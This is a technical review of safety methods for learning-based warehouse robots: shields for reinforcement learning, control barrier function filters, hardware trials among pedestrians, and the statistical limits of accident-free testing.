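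A♯ and a simplified version of SHARP both completed all 14,400 simulated cases, which combined four maps, six fleet sizes, six task rates and 100 random seeds. A case counted as failed if robots collided or no task progressed for 1,000 steps. Three other conventional planners failed in some settings because the maps violated their assumptions. On a tree-shaped map, A♯ finished the work a median of 16.7% sooner than SHARP. On the two maps with narrow loops, tasks waited longer under A♯ in 24 of 72 settings, probably because robots crowded around the nearest havens.

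These fleets had at most 30 robots, compared with 120 in the MIT study, and every robot needs its own haven. The two studies used different maps and tasks, so the results don't show which method moves more goods. A♯ guarantees that robots will finish without colliding, while the MIT repair step guarantees only that they won't collide.

Both guarantees depend on robots moving on time. Hirayama and colleagues exclude delays, breakdowns and positioning errors from their theorem. A robot that breaks down in a narrow aisle can't use its reserved way out, and it blocks the robots behind it until a person goes in to remove it.

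They also note that a learned policy could choose the tasks and havens, as long as every choice had to pass the same checks. Bad choices might slow the fleet, but the planner would still reject any task without a safe way out.

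## Shields that block unsafe moves on a grid

A mask that checks only the next step can let a robot drive into a place it can't safely leave. A shield is a mask that blocks every action that could lead to a violation of a stated property at any later time. Engineers compute it in advance from a formal model of the floor.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shielding into RL. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards, and otherwise doesn't interfere. It works the same way with almost any learning algorithm, so its guarantee covers the first random moves as well as the finished policy. The guarantee holds only while the shield is on and the model is correct.

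### One robot and one moving obstacle

Take a floor with five free cells, one of which is a dead-end pocket next to cell 1:

| Pocket | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Cell 4 | Cell 3 |

A robot shares this floor with a cart that somebody else drives. Engineers build the shield in four steps:

1. *Write down the property.* Linear temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as **G** for "always". Here the property is **G** ¬(robot and cart in the same cell). The logic can also express rules that involve memory, such as "after an emergency stop, the robot stands still until someone resets it".
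2. *Build a finite model.* A state consists of the two positions, which gives 25 states, 20 of them without a collision. At each step the robot waits or moves to a neighbouring cell, and so does the cart. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, though it may include more. This model therefore doesn't predict the cart's moves and allows all of them.
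3. *Find the states from which the robot can always keep the property.* Start with the set $W_0$ of the 20 collision-free states, and repeatedly remove those from which no action is certain to stay in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

   Post(s, a) is the set of all states that may follow action a in state s. When nothing more drops out, the remaining set W is called the winning region.
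4. *Permit an action only if every state that may follow lies in W.*

The first round removes the state with the robot in the pocket and the cart in cell 1. If the robot waits, the cart may drive into the pocket, and if the robot leaves, the cart may still be in cell 1. The second round removes the states with the robot in the pocket and the cart in cell 2 or 4, because the cart can reach cell 1 next. The third round removes nothing, so 17 states remain.

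When the robot is in cell 1 and the cart is in cell 3, the shield blocks moves to cells 2 and 4 because the cart could arrive there at the same moment. It also blocks the move into the pocket, because the cart could then close in and trap the robot, so the robot has to wait. A one-step mask would permit the move into the pocket, since no collision could happen there in the next step.

In this model, the shield never lets the robot enter the pocket, wherever the cart is. If the charger is in the pocket, the robot will eventually run out of battery. If the cart were too wide to enter the pocket, the shield would allow the robot in, because the robot could stay there safely indefinitely.

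*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested shields on four simulated grid maps with two learning robots each. Without a shield, the CQ-learning method averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in evaluation after 1,000 training episodes. With a shield, there were no collisions, and trips became shorter on three of the four maps. With a simpler learning method and no shield, raising the collision penalty didn't guarantee collision-free driving, and on two maps the robots learned to give up on reaching their targets. On one map, however, the simpler method had no collisions without a shield and needed 21 steps per trip, compared with 28 for shielded CQ-learning.

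### Why fleets are hard

The shield in that experiment is centralised. It checks the joint action of both robots and, if the action is unsafe, changes as few robots' moves as possible. To compute it, the software has to consider every combination of positions. On a floor of 100 cells, two robots have about 10,000 combinations and five robots have about 10 billion, before counting headings and loads. Ten robots with five actions each also have almost 10 million joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to compute a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

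Giving each robot its own small shield avoids the need for a joint model, but each shield has to treat all other robots as unpredictable obstacles. In a narrow aisle, this can leave a robot with no permitted action.

Suppose two shuttles work in an aisle that is three cells long, one cell wide and closed at both ends. Shuttle A stands in cell 1, shuttle B in cell 3, and cell 2 is empty. A's shield has two actions to check:

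- *Move to cell 2.* B may move there at the same time, so the shield blocks this.
- *Wait.* B may move to cell 2. A is then stuck, because B may drive into cell 1 if A waits, or stay in cell 2 if A moves. The shield blocks waiting as well.

Shuttle A has no permitted action, and by symmetry B has none either. The other starting positions in this aisle give the same result. Yet both shuttles could safely stand still forever. A central shield would block only one of the four joint actions here, the one in which both shuttles enter cell 2.

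As a compromise, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues assign each shield to a region of the floor instead of a robot. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow the move; otherwise it waits. With one shield for each 3 × 3 block, the two robots on the grid maps again did not collide, and their trips were 4 to 17% longer than with a central shield.

Regional shields also worked with four robots, which the central method could not handle. Over 20,000 training episodes in two simulated navigation tasks, shielded robots never collided, while unshielded robots collided 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. The unshielded robots still earned more reward in the second task because the penalty for a collision was only 1. The researchers drew the regions by hand, and each shield can handle only a limited number of robots at once, so a crowded crossing can still have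 too many robots for its shield.

### Obligations that other robots can rely on

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep one shield per robot but let each shield take account of rules that bind the others. They call such a rule a local obligation, and a set with one obligation per robot is a contract. For the aisle, a contract could be:

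- A never enters cell 3.
- B never leaves cell 3.

The two obligations together prevent a collision. A's shield can now let A wait, drive into cell 2 and come back, while B's shield only lets B wait. Every combination of permitted actions is safe, so the shuttles don't need to communicate while they drive.

Software certifies a contract before training begins. It checks that the obligations together imply the property for the whole fleet, and that the robots can keep them from the starting state onwards. The second check repeats the calculation of the winning region with a stricter condition. A state x stays in W only if each robot i has a non-empty set of actions $R^i$ such that

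$$\mathrm{Post}(x, a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R^1 \times \dots \times R^n$$

The set $R^i$ becomes robot i's mask. The state x includes every robot's position and, for each obligation, a small automaton that records whether the responsible robot has broken it.

Earlier methods also split a central shield into local ones. According to Adalat and colleagues, a method by Melcer and co-workers starts from a safe joint action and adds further actions for each robot as long as all combinations stay safe. In the aisle, this could let one shuttle use the middle cell, but which one would depend on the order in which the software adds actions, even if all the goods were at the other end. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, puts the robots in an order and lets each rely only on those before it. That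 would be enough for the two shuttles, since B can stay in cell 3 whatever A does. Contracts also cover cases in which each robot's obligation depends on the other's, and this circular dependence is sound because the software checks all the obligations at once.

Several contracts may pass, including the mirror image in which B gets the middle cell. During training, the software tries the certified contracts in blocks of episodes, then favours those with the highest recent reward but occasionally returns to the others.

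Adalat and colleagues prove three things. If all robots choose only permitted actions, the fleet never violates the property. If some certified contract permits the best safe policy, choosing among contracts doesn't rule that policy out, though they do not prove that training will find it. And switching between certified contracts is safe. The proofs depend on these assumptions:

- The finite model includes every transition that can happen and correctly represents every fact the rules mention.
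- Operation starts in a state that the contract covers.
- Each robot can work out its own mask from its observations and the name of the current contract, and always obeys it.
- The fleet changes contracts only between episodes, when the simulator resets.

The last assumption suits a simulator better than a warehouse that runs all day. A real fleet would first have to reach a state that the new contract covers, for example by parking. The third assumption is also fragile. If B's brakes fail and B rolls into cell 2, A's shield may still let A enter, because its safety calculation assumed B would stay put.

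### The RWARE warehouse

One of the six test environments in the 2026 paper is RWARE, a simulated warehouse where robots bring requested shelves to a goal. A robot can wait, drive forward, turn left or right, or pick up or put down a shelf. It earns a reward only when it delivers a requested shelf, and a new request then replaces the old one.

The simulator tracks robots and shelves in separate layers. An empty robot occupies only the robot layer, while a loaded one occupies both, so it can't pass through a parked shelf. If the robots' moves conflict, the simulator itself resolves the collision before updating their positions.

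The safety property is a rule against blocking traffic. An unloaded robot breaks it if it stands in the cell directly ahead of a queueing robot that carries a requested shelf and is still there after the step. The rule could reduce jams, and so the number of times someone has to walk in and clear one, but it doesn't cover collisions or people. It also doesn't apply when two loaded robots block each other.

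Separate shields can't enforce even this rule, because in some states the blocking robot and the carrier have to make compatible moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe whatever the carrier does. Adalat and colleagues therefore left ordinary separate shields out of the RWARE comparison. The table gives the size of the search in all six environments.

| Environment | Controlled agents | Rule | Contracts tried | Certified |
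|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 2 | Don't keep blocking a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |
| Car Platoon | 2 | Keep the gap to the car ahead within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | No deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | No failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | Keep a way back through the doors | 2 | 1 |

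None of the 16 RWARE contracts imposed obligations stricter than the fleet-wide rule, so the warehouse test mainly tests the joint check. It gives little evidence about whether the search finds useful extra obligations.

The paper compares two contract-based learners with unshielded learners, learners with cost limits, learners with ordinary shields, and central controllers. It reports that the contract-based learners earned more reward than learners with separate shields, wherever such shields could be built, and came close to a shielded central controller. The comparison with separate shields doesn't cover RWARE, where the only other shielded method was the central controller. The paper plots rewards as curves averaged over three runs of a million steps each.

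Training on RWARE took 0.96 hours with contracts, compared with 0.90 for the same learner without a shield and 1.23 for the shielded central controller. These times exclude the search for contracts. Certification during that search still uses the joint model of all robots and repeats the calculation for each candidate that implies the fleet-wide rule. Contracts therefore remove the central controller from daily operation, but the computation needed beforehand still grows exponentially with the number of robots. The experiment used two robots on a floor with three shelf columns, while the routing studies used 100 or more robots.

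Because the RWARE simulator resolves collisions, a perfect safety record there is no evidence that the policy avoids them. Two robots could head for the same cell at every step without breaking the rule. Nobody has tested how often the trained robots would have crashed without this correction, or anything that depends on braking distance or a late move. Connector, Level-Based Foraging and Pressure Plate also cancel conflicting moves, but in Car Platoon, contact damages the cars and ends the episode.

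With the simulator's correction turned off, the method could in principle enforce a rule against collisions. But nobody can certify that a maintenance worker will keep an obligation, so a shield would have to allow for every move the worker might make, as it does for the cart in the first example.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees are proofs about a model of the warehouse. If the model leaves out wheel slip, a cart that fits into the pocket, or a person on the grid, the shield can permit a move that ends in a collision. Researchers have responded in three main ways.

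One way to allow for slipping wheels is to use a more pessimistic model, in which each forward move may leave the robot where it was. This shrinks the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can guarantee safety. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, found a similar loss of safe states with continuous motion, which he divided into equal squares. The shield blocked an action throughout a square if taking it from any point there could lead to danger. With large squares, the shield sometimes had no safe action left even at the start, while small squares needed a lot of memory. In his simulations of two simple problems, neither of them a warehouse, the shielded systems had no safety violations. Adding a shield only after training also worked, but sometimes made the controller much worse at its task.

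Another reply is to accept a small risk and calculate it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute for each action a the lowest probability of a violation that the robot can still achieve after taking it, and call this val(a). With a strictness setting δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits an action if

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{val}(a')$$

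With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01, the limit is 0.02, but if it has a risk of 0.3, the shield permits actions with a risk of 0.6. This relative rule always leaves at least one action, which a fixed limit might not, but it allows the most added risk when even the safest action is dangerous. The risk values assume that the robot makes the safest choices afterwards, so a series of permitted but poor choices can add up to a much higher risk. If the robot stops making progress, the researchers' software loosens the shield until the robot moves again.

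The test used a simulated warehouse in which one learning forklift delivers packages among other forklifts, with a shield that looks ten steps ahead. Without the shield, 16% of training episodes ended with everything delivered. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight helped very little. An episode ends only with full delivery or a collision, so about 29% must still have ended in a crash with eight crossings shielded.

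Jansen and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by working out the risk from each of the other vehicles separately and then combining the results. This avoids much of the exponential growth, but it assumes that the risks are independent. That assumption may well fail when two forklifts react to each other near a busy exit.

The third reply is to learn the model from data and limit its error statistically. Jansen and colleagues learn the other vehicles' behaviour by counting which way they turn in different situations, and point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on how much data this takes. To estimate a probability to within ε, with 95% confidence, the inequality asks for

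$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent observations. Suppose a forklift at a crossing either turns or drives straight on. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 observations of that situation. If the shield relies on one such estimate at each of ten steps, the errors can add up to 0.1, so a calculated collision risk of 0.01 could really be 0.11. Reducing the total error to 0.001 would take about 184 million observations. The bound also assumes that drivers keep behaving as they did when the data was collected. Such limits may be good enough for traffic jams, but they are far too loose for rare injuries.

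Sensor errors can make a shield look up the wrong state even when its model is perfect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a shield that takes noisy sensor readings as input and adjusts the policy's action probabilities instead of rejecting actions as an ordinary shield would.

A robot can also learn to recognise dangerous states directly, without a formal model. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) first let a simulated robot crash freely on a 10 × 10 grid with one moving obstacle. They then trained a classifier to recognise states from which careless moves could cause a collision within two steps. On three new 15 × 15 grids, the robot explored freely until the classifier flagged a state as dangerous, then followed a hand-written rule to stand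 still or get out of the obstacle's path.

Entezami and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions than with ordinary exploration, but the classifier was right only 92% of the time, and when it misses a dangerous state, nothing stops the robot from making a random move. It also covers only the next two steps, so it could let the robot drive deep into a long dead-end aisle while the obstacle was still far enough away not to count as a danger, even if the obstacle could then follow and trap it.

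## Safety filters for robots that move among people

A shield works with a finite list of moves on a floor divided into cells, but a robot in a shared aisle sets its speed and steering from a continuous range, many times a second, and the people around it don't keep to a grid. Researchers therefore put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter changes the policy's proposed command as little as possible to keep the robot within a safe set. Most such filters use a control barrier function.

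### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is non-negative if the state is safe. For a robot that must stay 0.5 m away from an obstacle at distance d, the simplest choice is h = d − 0.5. To keep h from falling below zero, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant that the designer sets. If h falls as fast as this condition allows, it follows the curve $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any command that meets the condition keeps h on or above that curve, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

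Let γ be 1 per second. If the robot drives straight at a fixed obstacle with speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. At 2 m the robot may approach at 1.5 m/s, at 1 m only at 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it must stop. A larger γ allows later and harder braking. With γ = 3, the robot may still approach at 1.5 m/s when it is 1 m away.

Suppose the obstacle is now a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s. The distance shrinks by v + 1 metres each second, so at 1 m the condition is v + 1 ≤ 0.5, and the robot must back away at 0.5 m/s or faster. At that minimum speed the gap still closes, so the robot must back away faster and faster until, at 0.5 m, it matches the person's walking speed. A filter that treated the person as a fixed obstacle would let the robot drive forward at up to 0.5 m/s when they were 1 m apart.

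### Finding the nearest permitted command

At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

U is the set of commands the motors can carry out, and x is the current state. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is 1 m from a post straight ahead, and its policy outputs a command of 0.8 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left. The condition limits only the speed towards the post, so the nearest permitted command is 0.5 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left. If the policy had output 0.4 m/s forward, the filter would have left the command unchanged.

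For many robots, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Each additional person or rack adds one condition. The filter needs nothing from the policy except its proposed command, so it works with any policy, including a neural network trained by RL.

The safety proof assumes that the filter has exact positions and speeds, that the robot carries out each command immediately, that the filter recalculates continuously, and that a permitted command always exists. Real filters meet these assumptions only approximately. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies barrier functions to humanoid robots that rearrange themselves in a group. Its filter recalculates at fixed intervals and, between updates, treats a robot under human remote control as stationary. The paper therefore calls the filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee".

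### Barriers that a network learns

The barrier h = d − 0.5 ignores braking distance. A robot 2 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 1.5 m/s meets the condition, but if it can brake at only 0.6 m/s², it needs almost 1.9 m to stop. It ends up about 12 cm from the obstacle, well inside the 0.5 m margin.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, starts from this problem. A robot may still be some distance from an obstacle and yet be unable to avoid it, because of its speed, its heading or the obstacle's own motion. A better barrier is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on:

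$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; c(x(t))$$

Here c is the clearance at one moment, minus any margin. The states with V ≥ 0 are those from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, much like a shield's winning region. Recomputing V for every new scene takes too long, so Derajić trains neural networks in advance to approximate it. The networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the filter subtracts from the clearance. A wrong correction can make the robot brake too late, but it cannot make a position inside a detected obstacle count as safe.

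Learning the barrier weakens the guarantee, because the proof needs a permitted command at every state the barrier classifies as safe, and training only makes violations rare among the states it samples. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) reports how often this went wrong in 15 simulated systems. For a wheeled robot near a moving obstacle, 0.16% of the states the network classified as safe led to a violation, compared with 6% for an earlier training method that used no example solutions. The researchers rely on such tests and offer no formal bound on the error. The tests sampled states evenly, but a robot in a busy aisle would spend more time close to people, where an error matters most.

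Derajić and colleagues then put the same barrier on a real robot whose planner ignored people. One or two pedestrians deliberately cut across its path, and the robot avoided a collision in all ten trials. This is encouraging, but a robot that collided in one in ten such encounters would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a collision. In the run the paper shows in detail, the barrier value dipped slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed, because the wheels slipped and the perception was noisy and delayed. The researchers had allowed for such errors by training with robot and pedestrian outlines a few centimetres larger than the real ones.

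### Walking people in a mock warehouse

The closest match to a warehouse is *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025), a hardware study from the University of California San Diego funded by the Japanese company IHI. It combined learned barriers with Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates robots from different makers. Open-RMF assigned pick-and-place tasks and made robots wait at certain junctions, while a controller on each robot handled everything that got in the robot's way.

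The researchers steered each type of robot by hand for about 10 minutes and recorded two people walking for 30 minutes. They then laid the walking paths over the driving paths to create examples of collisions without putting anyone in front of a robot. They labelled a state as unsafe if a person and a robot came within 0.7 m of each other.

The moments just before such an encounter are harder to label, because the robot might still have been able to turn away. The learning method, from *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025), counts an unlabelled state as safe if some command leads from it to a state that the network rates as safe and that resembles the training data. Farrell's group trained separate barriers for fixed obstacles, pedestrians and other robots.

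Instead of solving a quadratic program, the controller predicts the result of 15 to 35 fixed combinations of speed and turning rate, discards those that lead to an unsafe barrier value, and picks the remaining one that best serves the goal. None of the combinations includes reversing. If a person walks straight at the robot, it can stop or turn away but cannot back off, which the barrier condition may require, so it has to start avoiding the person earlier.

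In the first tests, one to three robots drove to a goal past two fixed obstacles or one or two pedestrians, at top speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. There were 27 settings with ten runs each. Farrell and colleagues report no collisions, and the smallest clearance in their results is 0.77 m. Faster robots generally kept further from pedestrians. For example, a single robot passing two people left 0.92 m of clearance at the lowest speed and 1.14 m at the highest.

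The Open-RMF tests were tighter:

| Robots and top speed | Pedestrians | Minimum distance | Path length | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0.76 m | 17.9 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Four, 1.0 m/s | 2 | 0.71 m | 19.5 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Two, 1.5 m/s | 0 | 0.93 m | 15.7 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Two, 1.5 m/s | 2 | 0.74 m | 18.6 m | 1.03 m/s |

With two pedestrians present, paths were 9% longer for the four slower robots and 19% longer for the two faster ones, with little loss of speed. The distances stayed above the 0.7 m limit, once by only a centimetre. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its results and reports a safe distance in "nearly all scenarios".

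These are good results on real machines, but the study didn't compare the learned barriers with an ordinary obstacle-avoidance planner or with a robot that simply stops when someone comes near. It also didn't use an RL policy. The robots chose among the permitted commands using a fixed score for speed and progress.

A motion-capture system with cameras around the room tracked the positions of all robots and people. In a working warehouse, the robots would have to detect people with their own sensors, which miss some people. The controller also distinguishes people from objects by their average speed, so it may treat someone standing still as a fixed obstacle until they start to walk.

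The paper states that barrier functions can be proven to keep a robot out of unsafe states if the dynamics and obstacle information are correct. This holds for a function that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, which nobody has shown for these networks. Yu and colleagues say they aim for better control than existing methods achieve, not a complete guarantee of safety.

### A filter that sees only camera images

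A second hardware study, *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), did put a filter around an RL policy. The researchers built a photorealistic simulation of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library, in which an ordinary barrier filter with access to true positions corrected the robot's commands. A neural network then learned to produce the same corrections from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. On the real robot, the network ran alone, without a map, and took about 9 milliseconds per decision.

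Five people who did not appear in the training data walked around while the robot drove. The researchers tried three policies: one trained by RL, one trained to imitate an expert planner, and ViNT, a general navigation network. They ran each policy 30 times with the filter and 30 without. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Policy | Filter | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Hit an object | Ran out of time |
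|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | No | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| RL | Yes | 21 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Imitation | No | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Imitation | Yes | 22 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ViNT | No | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| ViNT | Yes | 19 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The filter reduced collisions with people across all three policies from 29 to 10 in 90 runs. This is a clear improvement, but a robot that hits someone in one of every nine runs is far from safe enough for a warehouse. The RL policy hit something in 18 of its 30 unfiltered runs, even though its reward included a collision penalty. With the filter, it mostly stopped hitting objects, but its collisions with people fell only from 10 to 6, which could be due to chance with so few runs.

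The network imitates solutions to the optimisation problem without solving it, so nothing guarantees that its output meets the barrier condition. It was also trained on only three places, and Yoo and colleagues leave transfer to new places for future work. A warehouse would be a harder test than a lobby because its pallets move every day.

### A forklift and a mast lift in simulation

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* simulates a warehouse robot near a forklift whose dynamics are unknown to it. The robot uses a behaviour tree, a set of rules that switches between controllers as conditions change. RL trains the controllers for moving, grasping and placing. The tree first checks whether the robot is safe from the forklift and triggers an emergency stop if it isn't.

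The researchers trained a network to estimate, for each action, whether the robot could still keep the tree's conditions afterwards. An action mask then removed the actions that failed this test. The idea is the same as in Derajić's value function V, but the network learned from recorded experience, without a model of how the forklift moves. The following results come from 1,000 simulated episodes per method:

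| Training | Task completed | Episodes in which the robot lost its item | Episodes with a forklift violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Penalties | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Constraints | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

The constraints worked perfectly for the item but only partly for the forklift, probably because the robot alone controls whether it lets go of the item, while its distance from the forklift also depends on where the forklift goes. A violation here means that the safety condition failed, not necessarily that there was a collision. Still, an emergency stop in one of every five episodes would be a nuisance in a real aisle, and the constraint was meant to prevent such stops. The first estimator also needed data from 5 million steps of driving by the unconstrained controller, which nobody could collect next to a real forklift.

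*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift* (Brescia, Maci and colleagues, 2023) studies a machine that raises a worker in a basket. The lift can injure that worker by swaying or tipping over, even if it never touches anything. The researchers modelled a real lift in a physics simulator, gave it a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and trained eight RL algorithms to reach a goal among three obstacles. They then tested the policies in a corridor-like space with twenty obstacles.

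None of the eight methods always kept the required distance. Constrained Policy Optimization did best, violating the constraint rarely and at very low speed. Another constrained method drove into obstacles hundreds of times at about 3 m/s. Three methods kept the average distance within the limit by the end of training, but the one with a safety filter that searches for the nearest safe action was not among them. The best policy's vibrations stayed negligible with the mast 3 m higher and 100 kg more in the basket.

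The reward as printed may explain some of the collisions. It penalises a lift inside an obstacle in proportion to the lift's distance from the obstacle's centre, so the penalty is largest at the edge and zero in the middle. A lift that has already entered would lose less reward by driving on to the centre than by turning back. This could be a misprint, but Brescia and colleagues give the same penalty in both the formula and the text. Their broader conclusion, that success in simple test environments is little evidence of success with industrial vehicles, is convincing either way.

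### Policies that come to rely on the filter

If a filter corrects every dangerous command during training, the policy may never learn to avoid giving one. A thesis on warehouse robots, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found signs of this. A simulated Turtlebot, a small research robot, had to drive through a warehouse using lidar, without being told where people and other moving obstacles were. Its reward encouraged it to keep its distance from obstacles and slow down near them. When it entered an unsafe state, a shield handed control to a cautious backup policy.

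Training with the shield reduced collisions by 25% compared with training without it, and the robot completed its task more easily. In deployment, however, the policy trained without the shield was safer, probably because the backup policy had handled the dangerous moments in training and the shielded learner had little practice with them. Even with the shield, three quarters of the training collisions remained, which is far too many for training among real people.

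Adding the constraint only after training avoids this dependence but can make the controller worse at its task, as Brorholt also found with shields. In the behaviour-tree study, the policy trained without constraints completed 78% of its tasks, but only 44% once the constraints were switched on. Forklift violations fell only from 37.7% to 34.4% of episodes. For example, a controller that had learned to finish its job by dropping the box from a height had no other way to do it once the mask blocked this, and ran out of time.

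Designers usually handle a policy's dependence on its safety filter by training with the filter, keeping it on in operation, and treating the two as one controller. They can also deduct some reward for each correction, so that the policy learns to need fewer, and test the policy with the filter off to see how much it depends on it. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) freeze a finished policy before adding their learned filter, so the policy cannot learn to depend on it. Their tests used simulated mazes and robot arms, without people. In the larger maze, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65% to 41% with the filter.

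### People the filter misses or misjudges

A filter cannot keep a robot away from a person the sensors have not detected. In the simulation by Yoo and colleagues, the filter with access to true positions ignored anyone outside the camera's recent view so that the network could learn to copy it. The robot still hit people in 7.3% of runs with this filter.

One way to handle blind spots is to assume that someone may be standing in every place the robot can't see, but this soon becomes impractical. With a margin of 0.5 m and γ = 1, a robot that allowed for a person stepping out from behind a rack and walking towards it at 1 m/s would have to stop 1.5 m short of the rack's end, and could never drive past. Cameras above the aisles could detect people the robots can't see, but cameras also fail. In practice, the filter needs to be backed up by a separate safety-rated scanner that can stop the robot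 whatever the filter's output.

Even a detected person may move in a way the filter did not predict. Suppose a robot approaches a standing person at 0.5 m/s and is 1 m away, which the condition allows. If the person starts walking towards it at 1 m/s, the robot should immediately be backing away at 0.5 m/s. One of the robots in Farrell's trials, the Megarover, can change its speed by only 0.6 m/s each second, so it would need 1.7 seconds to reach that speed. The barrier would fail, because the robot and the person would touch after about 0.8 seconds, although the contact would be much less dangerous because the robot would have almost stopped by then.

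Yoo and colleagues build the uncertainty into the barrier function h by subtracting a margin that grows with the possible error in the person's speed. They allow for a larger error along the person's path than across it, because people change pace more readily than direction. In simulation, the camera-based filter let the robot hit a person in 10.8% of runs with the margin and 15.3% without it. However, timeouts were more common with the margin, at 12.1% of runs compared with 9.2%. The researchers describe the margin as a precaution and do not claim that it achieves any particular probability of safety.

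### When no command is permitted

Two conditions can contradict each other. For example, the robot that must back away from an approaching person at 0.5 m/s may have a rack 0.8 m behind it. The same 0.5 m margin applies to the rack, which limits the robot's reverse speed to 0.3 m/s. If the robot can't move sideways, no command meets both conditions, and the optimisation problem has no solution. The conditions in the *Can I join you?* filter are strict, so it has no built-in way to resolve such a conflict.

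Derajić and colleagues let the filter violate the condition for a large penalty, so it always returns a command. If the penalties for the rack and the person are equal, the robot backs away at 0.4 m/s and misses each condition by 0.1 m/s. The person should count for more, so a designer can make that penalty much higher. The robot will then reverse at nearly 0.5 m/s and risk scratching the rack.

The other approach is to plan further ahead, so that the robot avoids places where it could be caught between a rack and a person. In principle, the value function V does this if its model includes both the rack and the ways people may move. With several people in a narrow aisle, however, there may be no state from which the robot can guarantee its distance from all of them, because any of them can walk up to it. The robot can then only slow down early and stop, leaving people to control the last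 half metre of separation.

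## What testing and proof can show before deployment

The most obvious evidence that a controller is safe is a record without accidents. The record has to be very long, because dangerous failures are probably rare enough that even an unsafe controller could run for weeks without one.

### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

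$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

A fleet must run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support a claim of at most one such failure per million hours, a rate in the range that machinery standards set for stopping functions. Running continuously, 1,000 robots would take 125 days to reach that total. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

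Farrell and colleagues had no collisions in 270 runs with their learned barriers. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.1% per run at 95% confidence.

The test hours also have to include dangerous situations. If a robot finds a person in its path once every 100 hours, 3 million hours contain 30,000 such encounters, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 encounters. If the site later becomes ten times as busy, the same evidence supports a limit of only ten failures per million hours. It is also doubtful that the robots' hours are independent, because 1,000 robots with the same policy share its flaws. They can also share conditions that the test missed. A test from April to August, for example, would not include low winter sun, which could blind every camera on the floor in the same week.

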